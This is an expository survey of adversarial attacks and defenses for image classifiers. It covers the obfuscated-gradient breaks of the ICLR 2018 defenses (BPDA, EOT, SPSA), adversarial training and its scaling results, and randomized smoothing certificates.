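Designers of detectors now test against informed attackers more often. *GraphRectify* (2026) and *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (2026) both include attacks that account for the detector. *USAD* (2026), which compares sets of images, describes a PGD attack that maximizes the classifier's loss minus the detector's statistic. The formula weights the two terms equally, so the attack may be wasteful in the way Bryniarski and colleagues described, and a good result against it would be weak evidence of robustness.

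*Learning to Verify* (2026) reports that training a detector against informed attacks can help. Without such training, its detector had an AUC of 0.98% under an informed PGD attack, meaning it rated almost every adversarial image as less suspicious than a natural one, and 99.80% of the attacks got past it. With the training, the AUC rose to 81.66%, but 53.80% of the attacks still got through.

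## Nine defenses at ICLR 2018 and their masked gradients

By late 2017, researchers who proposed a defense usually tested it against iterative attacks such as PGD and the Carlini–Wagner attack, and several new defenses withstood them. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) accepted thirteen papers on defenses for its 2018 meeting. Nine of them claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the model, without a formal proof. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) retested the nine and found that seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of the seven almost completely and one partly, and posted their results in February, about three months before the meeting.

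Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for any defense where following the gradient is not a useful way to search for adversarial examples. In a conference talk, they denied that this was just gradient masking, and argued that if it were, seven of the nine defenses would not have relied on it. Their argument is about how poorly researchers recognized masking in 2018, but the two terms describe the same failure.

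### Three ways to lose the gradient

Athalye and colleagues call a gradient shattered if it is missing or wrong because the defense includes a step that has no derivative or is numerically unstable. Thermometer encoding, by Buckman and colleagues, replaces each pixel's brightness with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, a brightness of 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.67 leaves the row unchanged, so the derivative is zero, and just above 0.7 the next zero becomes a one. Buckman and colleagues wanted to break the near-linearity that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples, and losing the gradient was a side effect.

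Gradients are stochastic if the defense makes random choices each time it classifies an image. Xie and colleagues enlarged each 299-by-299 photograph to a random size of up to 330 pixels and placed it at a random position in a 331-by-331 frame. A gradient computed for one size and position may be of little use to an attacker once they change.

Vanishing or exploding gradients come from long computations, usually a loop that runs before the classifier. By the chain rule, the gradient through a loop is a product with one factor per step. Over 200 steps, a factor of 0.9 at each step shrinks the gradient to less than a billionth of its size, and a factor of 1.1 multiplies it by about 190 million. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN have this problem because each runs a long search for a cleaner version of the image.

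Defensive distillation does not fit neatly into any of these types. Its gradients vanish because the softmax is saturated, rather than because the computation is long. Rounding then turns the remaining small values into zeros, which Athalye and colleagues would count as numerical instability and therefore as shattering. The same fault still occurs by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports gradients of zero in networks trained on voting data. These networks often gave one class a probability of exactly 1 because floating-point numbers have limited precision, and a modified version of Croce and Hein's loss overcame the problem.

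### A stand-in on the backward pass

A network computes its output in a forward pass, from the image to the label, and its gradient in a backward pass, from the loss to the image. Athalye and colleagues' main attack technique, Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation (BPDA), treats the two passes differently:

1. Run the image through the real defense and classifier, and compute the loss.
2. On the way back, replace the step that has no useful derivative with a smooth function that does roughly the same thing.
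3. Move the image a small distance along the resulting gradient, and start again with the real defense.

Before classifying an image, many defenses apply a filter designed to leave normal images almost unchanged. The simplest stand-in for the filter is therefore the identity function, which returns its input and has a slope of 1.

Suppose a defense rounds each pixel to the nearest multiple of 0.2, and take a single pixel with a brightness of 0.42. If u is the rounded brightness, let the correct class lead by 0.45 − u, so that the label is correct as long as u is below 0.45. The pixel rounds to 0.4 and the lead is 0.05. Brightening it to 0.43 changes neither number, so the true gradient is zero and PGD has nothing to follow. With the identity as a stand-in for the rounding, the lead seems to fall as the pixel gets brighter, and the attack raises the brightness by, say, 0.03 per step:

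| Pixel | After rounding | Lead of the correct class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.45 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.48 | 0.4 | 0.05 |
| 0.51 | 0.6 | −0.15 |

The classifier is wrong after three steps. The attacker needs the real rounding on the forward pass to know when this happens. With the identity on both passes, the attack would compute a lead of −0.03 at 0.48 and stop there, although the defended classifier still gives the correct label. Athalye and colleagues found that using the stand-in on both passes failed completely against PixelDefend and was many times less effective against thermometer encoding.

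For thermometer encoding, the identity will not do, because one pixel becomes ten digits. They replaced the k-th digit with

min(max(x − k/10, 0), 1)

A brightness of 0.66 then gives 0.56, 0.46, 0.36, 0.26, 0.16, 0.06 and four zeros. Rounding every positive value up to 1 restores the original code. The printed formula rounds down, presumably by mistake, which would give ten zeros. As the pixel brightens, each of the six positive values rises with a slope of 1.

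Buckman and colleagues had tested their defense with an attack designed for the encoding. Under that attack, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 50% with an L∞ limit of 0.031, or 8 of 256 brightness levels. BPDA reduced it to 0%. Adding adversarial training had raised the reported accuracy to 80%, but BPDA reduced that to 30%, well below the roughly 50% that adversarial training reached without the encoding. Athalye and colleagues blamed the weak attack used in training, which had not made the network robust to a stronger one.

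### Averaging over the randomness

Against a randomized defense, the attacker wants an image that fools the classifier for most random choices. If t is a random transformation and f is the classifier, the goal is to change the average of f(t(x)) over all t. Expectation over Transformation (EOT), a technique from earlier work by Athalye and others, relies on the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

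∇ E[f(t(x))] = E[∇ f(t(x))]

At each step, the attacker samples several transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and moves the image along the average gradient. If brightening a pixel helps the attacker under 60% of transformations and hurts by the same amount under the other 40%, a single sample gives the wrong direction 40% of the time. Averaging over 100 samples reduces that to about 2%.

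The random resizing defense has 12,528 combinations of size and position. Its designers tested it with an attack on a fixed set of combinations (21, according to Uesato and colleagues), which left accuracy at 32.8% on images that the network had originally classified correctly. They called an attack on many more combinations "computationally impossible". EOT draws a fresh sample at every step, so it never has to process all the combinations together and doesn't overfit to a fixed set, as the original attack had. With EOT, accuracy fell to 0.0%, even when Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the classifier was wrong in ten runs out of ten.

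Athalye and colleagues found the other randomized defense harder to break. *Stochastic Activation Pruning for Robust Adversarial Defense* (2018) introduces SAP, which randomly switches off neurons in a trained network. Strongly active neurons are more likely to stay on, and SAP scales up the outputs of those that do. Its designers had tested it only against single-step attacks. Athalye and colleagues summed the gradients from ten runs at each step of their attack and reported that accuracy fell to 0%.

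The original attack on stochastic activation pruning (SAP) targeted a weakened copy of the defense. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, explain that SAP averages its output over many runs and that Carlini's copy left this out. To match the published accuracy on normal images, Carlini had doubled the number of random draws that decide which neurons stay on. A neuron of average activity stays on with a probability of about 63% at the prescribed setting and 86% at the doubled one, so the copy was much less random than the real defense. Against a correct version, the original attack reached its target class less than half the time, even after more than 10,000 steps.

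However, adversarial images made for the same network without SAP succeeded 70% of the time, which is a sign of masking. Dhillon, who was SAP's lead author, and Carlini therefore kept the random pruning on the forward pass and removed it from the backward pass. This use of BPDA lowered accuracy to 0.1%, which confirmed the original verdict, although the evidence for that verdict had been wrong for more than two years. Dhillon and Carlini also warn that BPDA often makes an attack less effective because it follows an incorrect gradient.

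### Reparameterization and the two generative defenses

*Defense-GAN* (2018) describes a defense built on a generative adversarial network (GAN), whose generator G turns a short list of random numbers, z, into an image. To classify an image x, the defense uses gradient descent to search for the z whose image G(z) is closest to x, then classifies G(z) instead. If the generator can only produce normal digits, the perturbation should disappear.

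Differentiating through the whole search gives useless gradients. Reparameterization avoids the search by changing the variable that the attacker optimizes. In general, if the defense is a function g, the attacker writes the image as h(z), where h is differentiable and g(h(z)) = h(z), so that the defense leaves the image alone. For Defense-GAN, h is the generator itself, and the problem becomes

minimize ‖G(z) − x‖² + c · loss(G(z))

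Every candidate is an image produced by the generator, so a perfect search would return it unchanged. The attacker therefore needs only the gradient through the generator. This attack always found an adversarial example, at less than one and a half times the distance needed for an undefended network. The generator can produce digits that the classifier gets wrong, which contradicts the idea behind the defense.

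In practice, Defense-GAN's search is imperfect, so it shifts the attacker's image slightly and usually undoes the attack. Athalye and colleagues fell back on BPDA with the identity function, which lowered accuracy only to 55%, making Defense-GAN the one defense they broke only partly. Their changes had L2 distances of up to about 4, a size at which people begin to notice changes to a digit.

Stronger attacks on Defense-GAN followed. A later version of *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017) describes an attack that searches over the generator's input z and averages the loss over random noise, so that the result survives Defense-GAN's own imprecise search. This attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy to between 3% and 5%. In *On Breaking Deep Generative Model-based Defenses and Beyond*, Chen, Xie and Zhu (2020) found that BPDA is weak here because it assumes the adversarial image is close to one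 the generator can produce. Their attack runs the defense's search to the end, then differentiates through only its last five steps.

Chen and colleagues compared the two attacks on the task of telling 3s from 5s, with pixels scaled from −1 to 1, which doubles all distances. When the generator used only 8 numbers to describe a digit, BPDA needed an average L2 distance of 11.60 and the new attack needed 5.76. With 32 numbers, the distances were 7.13 and 5.57. A generator with more numbers can match an image more closely, which helps BPDA. They suspected that this was why BPDA had done as well as it did in 2018, when the generator used 128 numbers.

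PixelDefend, by Song and colleagues, uses a model that estimates how probable an image is, one pixel at a time. It adjusts the pixels within a limit to make the image more probable. Song and colleagues ruled out an attack through the whole procedure because the gradients vanish and the attack requires a lot of computation. An attacker using BPDA runs the procedure on the forward pass but skips it on the backward pass, which reduced accuracy from 46% to 9%.

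### The results

The table gives the accuracy that each defense's designers reported under attack and the accuracy after the attacks by Athalye and colleagues. It lists thermometer encoding twice.

| Defense | Dataset | Norm and limit | Claimed | After attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 50% | 0% |
| The same with adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 80% | 30% |
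| Input transformations | ImageNet | normalized L2, 0.01 | over 60% | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.015 | no figure (detector) | 2% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | no comparable figure | 0% (0.1% in the erratum) |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | L∞, 0.031 | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 46% | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | MNIST | L2, about 4 | over 95% (strongest model, no limit) | 55% |
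| Adversarial training with PGD | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.031 | 47% | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | L∞, 0.015 | 16% | not lowered |

Both defenses that survived use adversarial examples in training. Na and colleagues, who proposed the cascade version, had originally tested it with a strong attack, so the 16% accuracy they reported was not inflated. PGD training reaches over 70% at the same perturbation limit.

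Guo and colleagues tried five input transformations to clean a picture: cropping and rescaling, storing fewer brightness levels, JPEG compression, and two randomized methods that rebuild parts of the image. One of these, image quilting, replaces small patches with similar patches from clean images. EOT alone broke cropping, which is random, and BPDA alone broke JPEG compression and the reduced brightness levels, which lack a derivative. The two randomized methods also lack a derivative, so the attack on them combined EOT and BPDA.

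Local intrinsic dimensionality describes how an image's nearest neighbors are spread out inside the network. For k neighbors at distances r₁ to rₖ, the estimate is

LID = −1 / [ (1/k) · Σ log(rᵢ/rₖ) ]

The value is high when all the neighbors are about equally far away. Neighbors at distances of 1, 2 and 4 give a value of 1.4, while neighbors at 3, 3.5 and 4 give 7.1. Ma and colleagues found higher values for adversarial images than for normal ones and trained a detector on the difference. They also tried an attack that lowered the value during the search. It never succeeded, because its gradient pulls the image toward its current neighbors, but the neighbors change as the image moves.

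Athalye and colleagues ignored the detector and made adversarial images that the classifier mislabeled with high confidence. The detector accepted 97% of these images, compared with 98% of normal images.

### Warning signs

Athalye and colleagues list four symptoms of masked gradients:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones. An iterative attack has more chances to find a mistake, so if it does worse, it has probably got stuck.
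- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones, as Papernot and colleagues had seen with their substitute networks.
- Attacks with no limit on the perturbation succeed less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could replace the picture with one from another class.
- Random search finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none. They suggest trying at least 100,000 random points around each image.

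Every defense they knew to have masked gradients showed at least one of these symptoms, and some of the evidence was already in the original papers. Buckman and colleagues had reported that images transferred from another network reduced accuracy to 67%, while their white-box attack left it at 80%. An attack with no limit on perturbation size had fooled the strongest version of Defense-GAN less than 5% of the time, and the failed attack by Ma and colleagues also had no limit. *Busting the Paper Ballot* adds a related symptom found in one network, where the effect of an attack did not grow steadily as the limit increased, even though a larger limit allows every perturbation that a smaller one does.

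A defense without these symptoms may still be weak, and Athalye and colleagues did not claim that the list was complete. Newer papers often include such checks. *DRIFT* (2025) reports tests with BPDA and EOT, and compares the computed gradient with the measured change in the loss over short steps. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were neither tiny nor huge. This is good evidence that the gradient was correct at the image, but the longest step had an L2 norm of only 0.01. A change of one brightness level in every color value of a 224-by-224 photograph has a norm of about 1.5, so the check covers only a small part of the region that an attacker can search.

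The choice of stand-in also affects the result. *Keep It Real* (2025) examines defenses that compress an image and reconstruct it before classification. One of them resisted attacks that used its true gradients but failed when the attacker used a trained neural network as the stand-in on the backward pass.

### What the attacker may know

Athalye and colleagues showed their results to the designers of the defenses and reported two of the replies in footnotes. Guo and colleagues, who had earlier called the attacker's ignorance of the random choices "particularly crucial", said that their defense may be stronger if the attacker does not know exactly how the quilting works. Ma and colleagues said that they had never intended their measure as a defense, only as a way to study adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues had tested it because they thought it natural to ask whether it would work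 as one. That was reasonable, but it means that the seven broken "defenses" include one that its designers did not consider a defense.

Guo and colleagues' reply raises the question of what a defender may keep secret. Athalye and colleagues let a defender keep some things secret, such as the model's weights or the random values drawn for a particular image. But they argue that an attacker should at least know the architecture and training method and be able to query the model. They also reject artificial limits on the attacker's computing power. If adversarial examples take ten seconds to make for one model and one second for another, they do not regard the first model as more robust.

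Hashemi, Cusack and Keller (2018), in *Stochastic Substitute Training*, tested how much keeping a defense secret helps. Their attacker sees the logits but does not know that a defense exists. The attacker adds different amounts of random noise to copies of the images, records the defended model's logits, and trains a substitute model to reproduce them. From the noisy copies, the substitute learns how the defended model's scores change around each image. Adversarial examples made with the substitute fooled a network with thermometer encoding. They also evaded Defense-GAN used as a detector, though there the attacker knew about the detector and could see its output. Two black-box attacks did much worse on the same defenses, so hiding the logits may help a defender more than hiding the method.

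Another objection was that some designers had combined several methods, while Athalye and colleagues broke each one separately. Athalye and colleagues replied that a combination of weak defenses is usually not much stronger than its best member. They mostly did not test combinations with adversarial training, but thermometer encoding with adversarial training did worse than adversarial training alone, and adding PixelDefend to adversarial training brought no improvement.

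### Measuring the slope instead of computing it

Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind were finishing a study when this one appeared, and they had reached similar conclusions with a different method. Where gradients were unavailable or useless, they used SPSA, an optimization method from 1992. It moves every pixel of an image x up or down by a small amount δ in a random pattern v, measures the loss at x + δv and x − δv, and estimates the slope from the difference. The attack averages many such estimates, takes a step, and then moves to the nearest allowed image.

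SPSA can estimate a slope through a rounding step because δ is not infinitely small. In the earlier example, with the pixel at 0.42 and δ at 0.1, the attack tests 0.52 and 0.32. These round to 0.6 and 0.4, where the correct class's lead is −0.15 and 0.05, so the estimated slope is −0.2/0.2 = −1, the same as the slope assumed in BPDA. If δ is only 0.01, both test points round to 0.4 and the estimate is zero. However, SPSA is orders of magnitude less efficient than an attack with a usable gradient.

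On ImageNet, with changes of up to 2 brightness levels, SPSA reduced the accuracy of a classifier protected by JPEG compression from 15% to 0%. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 levels, it reduced PixelDefend's accuracy from 75% to 10%. The 75% is not directly comparable with the 46% in the table, because Uesato and colleagues measured it on their own version of PixelDefend, using FGSM images transferred from the undefended network.

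They still used ordinary gradients where these worked. Against random resizing, they drew one random size and position per step and reduced accuracy from 36% to 1%. Averaging over several draws within each step is not always necessary, presumably because the errors cancel over many small steps. They also attacked a detector based on PixelDefend's probability model, which had flagged 99.7% of ordinary PGD images and 1% of natural ones. When they added the image's probability to the attack's loss, the detector flagged none of the attack images.

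Uesato and colleagues had predicted which defenses would fail by asking whether the original tests would have found adversarial examples if any existed. Adversarial training was the only defense they did not suspect, but they checked it too, in case the network had learned to mask its gradients. The network's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 51% under SPSA and 47% under PGD, and SPSA succeeded and PGD failed on only 0.2% of the images.

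## Adversarial training and certified defenses

Adversarial training kept almost all of its reported accuracy in both of the 2018 studies, and later attacks have reduced it only a little more. The defender attacks the network during training and teaches it the correct labels for the resulting images, rather than filtering the image or hiding the gradient. Certified defenses rely instead on a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the network's answer. This guarantee is narrower than the word "certified" suggests, because it doesn't cover larger perturbations. Accuracy under attack has risen a lot since 2017, but the best networks still misclassify about a quarter of attacked CIFAR-10 images.

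### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on the training images small. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss an attacker could cause within the perturbation limit:

minimize over θ: average over (x, y) of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

Here y is the correct label of image x. The inner maximization is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimization is training. Problems of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald's work from 1939 on. The formula gives the defender a definite goal, which is to make the loss small even for the worst allowed perturbation. If the defender achieves this, every allowed attack fails, including attacks that nobody has invented yet.

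Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of useful size, so the group approximated it with PGD. The training loop is as follows:

1. Take a batch of training images and move each one to a random point within the limit.
2. Run PGD against the current network. On CIFAR-10, the group used seven steps of 2 brightness levels each and a limit of 8 levels.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss at the resulting images with respect to the weights, and adjust the weights to lower the loss.
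4. Take the next batch and attack the changed network afresh.

Step 3 treats the adversarial image as fixed, although changing the weights may also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimization, justifies this for smooth functions. Suppose two perturbations cause losses of 3 and 2. If a small change in the weights lowers the first loss to 2.9, the worst-case loss also falls to 2.9, as long as the second loss stays below that. Real networks do not meet the theorem's conditions, because their functions have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. The group therefore relied on experiments, in which the loss on adversarial images fell steadily during training.

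The method needs large networks because a robust decision boundary has a more complicated shape than an ordinary one. It has to avoid a whole cube around each training image, while an ordinary boundary only has to pass between the images. When the group trained very small networks against PGD, the networks gave every image the same label, even though networks of that size classified accurately after ordinary training.

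### The case for PGD

A network trained this way is only as robust as the training attack is strong. The group's main evidence for PGD was that PGD runs ended at many separate maxima of almost equal height. If other gradient attacks also end at maxima of that height, a network that withstands PGD should withstand them too. The group compared this to cryptography, where a cipher only has to resist attackers with limited computing time. The comparison is loose because the claim about PGD is a conjecture based on experiments with two small datasets.

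Their CIFAR-10 network had the following accuracy at a limit of 8 brightness levels:

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |
| PGD with the Carlini–Wagner loss, 30 steps | 46.8% |
| PGD images from a second network trained the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD images from an ordinarily trained network | 86.0% |

In these results, attacks with many steps do more damage than FGSM, and direct attacks do more damage than transferred ones. This is reassuring because masked gradients could reverse either comparison, as happened with defensive distillation.

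The result has also held up against years of better attacks. RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests models with a standard set of four attacks called AutoAttack, lists this defense's robust accuracy as 44.04%, less than two percentage points below the original 45.8%.

The MNIST results are a little less solid. At a limit of 0.3, accuracy fell from 93.2% under one attack run of 40 steps to 89.3% under 20 runs of 100 steps. Mądry and colleagues also reported quite good accuracy on MNIST for L2 perturbations of up to 4.5, a size they thought might confuse even a person. They had trained the network only against L∞ perturbations and tested it here only with PGD, so masked gradients could explain the result.

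### Training on one-step examples

PGD training is slow because every update requires a new multi-step attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had trained on FGSM examples, which need only one extra gradient computation, and this faster method went through its own cycle of defenses and attacks.

Mądry and colleagues found that networks trained on FGSM examples had no robustness to PGD when ε was large. FGSM produces a narrow range of perturbations and uses the correct label to compute them, so a network can learn to infer the label from the perturbation. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had named this effect label leaking in 2016. When ε is small, the loss is often close to linear over the allowed perturbations, so FGSM finds nearly the same images as PGD, and training on them gives robustness to PGD.

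One-step training can also mask gradients. The training loss falls if the network becomes robust, but also if the loss surface bends near each image so that a single step fails to find an adversarial example. Testing only with FGSM cannot distinguish these outcomes. Papernot and colleagues had seen signs of masking in their FGSM-trained networks, which a substitute attack fooled far more often than a direct one. Mądry and colleagues cite a result by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, who reported 70% accuracy under FGSM with ε at 0.7. That figure cannot reflect robustness, because an attacker who may change each pixel by 0.5 can turn every picture into the same gray square.

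In 2017, Tramèr, Kurakin and others tried training a network on adversarial examples generated using other networks, so that it could not weaken the attack by distorting its own gradient. They intended this to stop attacks transferred from other networks. According to Mądry and colleagues, PGD still reliably found adversarial examples when applied directly to such a network.

Researchers later returned to one-step training and added random noise before the step. Two such methods from 2020 have robust accuracies of 43.21% and 43.93% on RobustBench, almost as high as the original PGD training and with a smaller network. But one-step training can fail suddenly, a problem called catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) compares four versions on CIFAR-10 at a limit of 12/255:

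| Training method | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 80.23% | 0.00% |
| FGSM from a random start | 61.65% | 0.00% |
| FGSM with added noise (N-FGSM) | 62.56% | 30.17% |
| FGSM with an adjusted norm (lᵖ-FGSM) | 71.12% | 32.13% |

At a limit of 2/255, plain FGSM training gave 74.72% accuracy under AutoAttack, so the collapse depends on the size of the perturbation. Ordinary accuracy is not a reliable sign of the collapse, since the two networks that lost all their robustness had the highest and lowest ordinary accuracy of the four. The paper's own proposal, the last method in the table, may still mask gradients to some extent. At 8/255, its accuracy was 51.31% under 50-step PGD but 42.43% under AutoAttack, a much wider gap than for the original PGD-trained network.

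Robust overfitting is a separate problem that also affects training with many-step attacks. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows it in a network trained on CIFAR-10 against ten-step PGD. Robust accuracy on the test images peaked just after the first cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100, and then fell. In catastrophic overfitting, the network learns to defeat one weak training attack. Here the training attack still works, but the network fits its training images too closely. Stopping training at the peak avoids the drop in accuracy.

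### More data and larger networks

Most of the progress since 2017 has come from more training images and larger networks. The table shows selected CIFAR-10 results from RobustBench at a limit of 8/255. WideResNet is a common type of image network, and the two numbers after the name give its depth and width.

| Year of publication | Added training images | Network | Ordinary accuracy | Robust accuracy |
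|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | none | WideResNet-34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | unlabeled photographs | WideResNet-28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2020 | none | WideResNet-70-16 | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| 2020 | extra photographs | WideResNet-70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 2021 | 100 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic | WideResNet-70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% |
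| 2024 | 300 million synthetic | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The two rows for 2020 come from the same study and use the same architecture, so the extra photographs probably account for most of the nearly nine-point difference. Network size also matters. With 100 million synthetic images, the 2021 method reached 58.50% with a small network, 63.38% with a medium one and 66.10% with the large one in the table.

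The generative model that produces synthetic images can be trained on the CIFAR-10 training set, so the defender needs no new photographs. The quality of the synthetic images seems to matter as well as their number, since the 2023 method used a better generator and gained more than four points with half as many images.

The 2024 record was still the best verified result on the leaderboard in April 2026. Another entry seemed to beat it by adding MeanSparse to the same network, a step that suppresses small deviations of the network's internal features from their averages. The modified network's accuracy was 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack with BPDA lowered it to 73.10%, below the figure for the network without MeanSparse. Part of the apparent gain therefore came from using an attack that did not fit the defense.

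*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares 186 robust models with ordinary ones. It ranks models by AutoAttack alone, which puts MeanSparse first. Its newest CIFAR-10 models date from 2024, so either progress on this test has slowed or researchers have stopped submitting their models.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) raised the record on ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, from 59.6% to 71.0% in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*. They trained a network with a billion parameters on more than a billion captioned images from the web. In their experiments, a larger network helped little without more data: their huge model beat their large one by 0.2 points when trained on the standard ImageNet training set, and by 2.2 points when trained on a set about ten times the size. No later result seems to have passed 71.0%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*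 (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, November 2026) used four high-performing robust classifiers, the best of which had 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images.

Tasks with many similar classes remain harder. On CIFAR-100, which has the same image size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes, the best model on RobustBench has a robust accuracy of 42.66% and an ordinary accuracy of 75.22%.

### How far scaling could go

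The CIFAR-10 record came from a study of how robustness grows with computation. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the loss. For perfect synthetic data it reduces to

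loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited amounts of both.

The formula showed that earlier researchers had trained networks that were too large on too few images. With the same amount of training computation, a network with 79 million parameters reached 71.59% and beat the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The network that reached 73.71% required more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations.

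The same formula predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching that level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest processors of 2024. The forecast extrapolates to about a billion times the compute of the largest training run, and it assumes the training methods and architectures of the time. It is better evidence that those methods were inefficient than that robust accuracy cannot rise much above 90%.

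Bartoldson and colleagues also looked for a cause of the ceiling in the images themselves. Three members of the team and GPT-4 tried to classify the 2,629 test images that the record network got wrong under attack. The three people recognized about 64% of them on average. Assuming they would have classified all the other test images correctly, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%. The team judged 727 of the images invalid because the original label no longer fitted what the picture showed. In 39% of these, the attack had made the picture look so clearly like something else that most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

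Without the invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rises to 79.49%. The close match between the human figure and the predicted ceiling may be partly luck, since the human figure depends on three people who knew the project and the ceiling on a very long extrapolation. The invalid images are still a problem for the benchmark, because the limit of 8/255 is supposed to exclude changes that alter what a picture shows, and it does not always do so on small images. The problem should grow as networks become more robust, because a successful attack will have to change the picture in more meaningful ways.

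### What robustness costs

Training against a ten-step attack takes about nine times the usual computation per update, according to Bartoldson and colleagues. Wang and colleagues saved computation on their largest ImageNet network by training mostly on images reduced to 84 by 84 pixels with a two-step attack, then finishing on full-size images with a three-step attack. The training still took about 12 times as much computation as the previous record, and would have taken about 250 times as much without these savings.

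In a smaller experiment, using a one-step attack in the first stage of training led to the same final robust accuracy (52.5%) as using a three-step attack, as long as training ended with a three-step attack. When training ended with a one-step attack, robust accuracy fell to 50.6%.

Robust networks also make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks do. Where figures were available, Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same architecture and found the robust ones less accurate by an average of 7.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The ten most robust CIFAR-10 models had an average accuracy of 93.65%, while the best ordinary model had 99.5%, so the robust models made almost 13 times as many errors. These extra errors occur even when nobody attacks the system. The loss of accuracy may shrink with scale, however. The billion-parameter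 network by Wang and colleagues had 83.9% accuracy on unaltered ImageNet images, about 7 points below the best ordinary model in Bunzel's comparison.

Training against one norm gives only partial protection against others. Wang and colleagues list robust ImageNet networks trained only against L∞ perturbations. One earlier network had 56.2% accuracy under L∞ attack, 47.9% under L2 attack with a limit of 2, and 23.9% under L1 attack with a limit of 75. That L1 limit lets an attacker turn 25 pixels from black to white, and the network's training did not include this kind of change. The billion-parameter network did much better, with 70.4% in L2 and 46.7% in L1, but the L1 attack still succeeded far more often than the L∞ attack.

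A robust network also does not necessarily divide images into categories as people do. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to make 1,008 pictures on which two robust classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. Each choice matched exactly one classifier, so the classifiers' average agreement with the participants had to be 50%, and each one's agreement was close to that. A better comparison uses 17 other robust models that had no part in making the pictures. They agreed with the participants 67.3% of the time, while the participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time.

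Progress on these benchmarks has not reached widely used products either. Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) found in *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* that slightly perturbed images still mislead commercial AI models that answer questions about pictures.

### Randomized smoothing

A future attack could lower any of the robust accuracies above, but a certified defense provides a lower bound on robust accuracy. The most flexible method, randomized smoothing, works with almost any classifier. To classify an image, the defender makes many copies, adds independent random noise to every pixel of each, runs the classifier on all of them, and returns the most common label.

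The proof concerns this vote, not the classifier's answer to a single image. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, give the radius within which the winning label cannot change as

r = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ is a lower bound on the probability of the most common label under noise, and p₂ is an upper bound on the probability of the runner-up. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. With two classes, p₂ is 1 − p₁ and the formula simplifies to

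r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p₁)

If σ is 0.5 and the top class wins 99% of the time, r is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16, so no perturbation with a smaller L2 norm can change the top class.

The reason is that an attacker can only move the center of the cloud of noisy copies. If the move is short compared with σ, the old and new clouds overlap heavily, and the classifier sees mostly the same images. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) made the version based on the worst possible classifier standard. For two classes, the worst case is a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's move. After a move of length d, the top class then still wins with probability

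Φ( Φ⁻¹(p₁) − d/σ )

In the example, this probability falls from 99% to 91% after a move of 0.5, to 63% after a move of 1, and to 50% after a move of 1.16. No other classifier with the same p₁ loses votes faster, so the proof doesn't require knowing the network's weights or gradients, and masked gradients cannot make the radius too large. Smoothing also differs from the randomized defenses at ICLR 2018, which EOT broke by attacking the average over their random choices, because it limits how fast that average can change.

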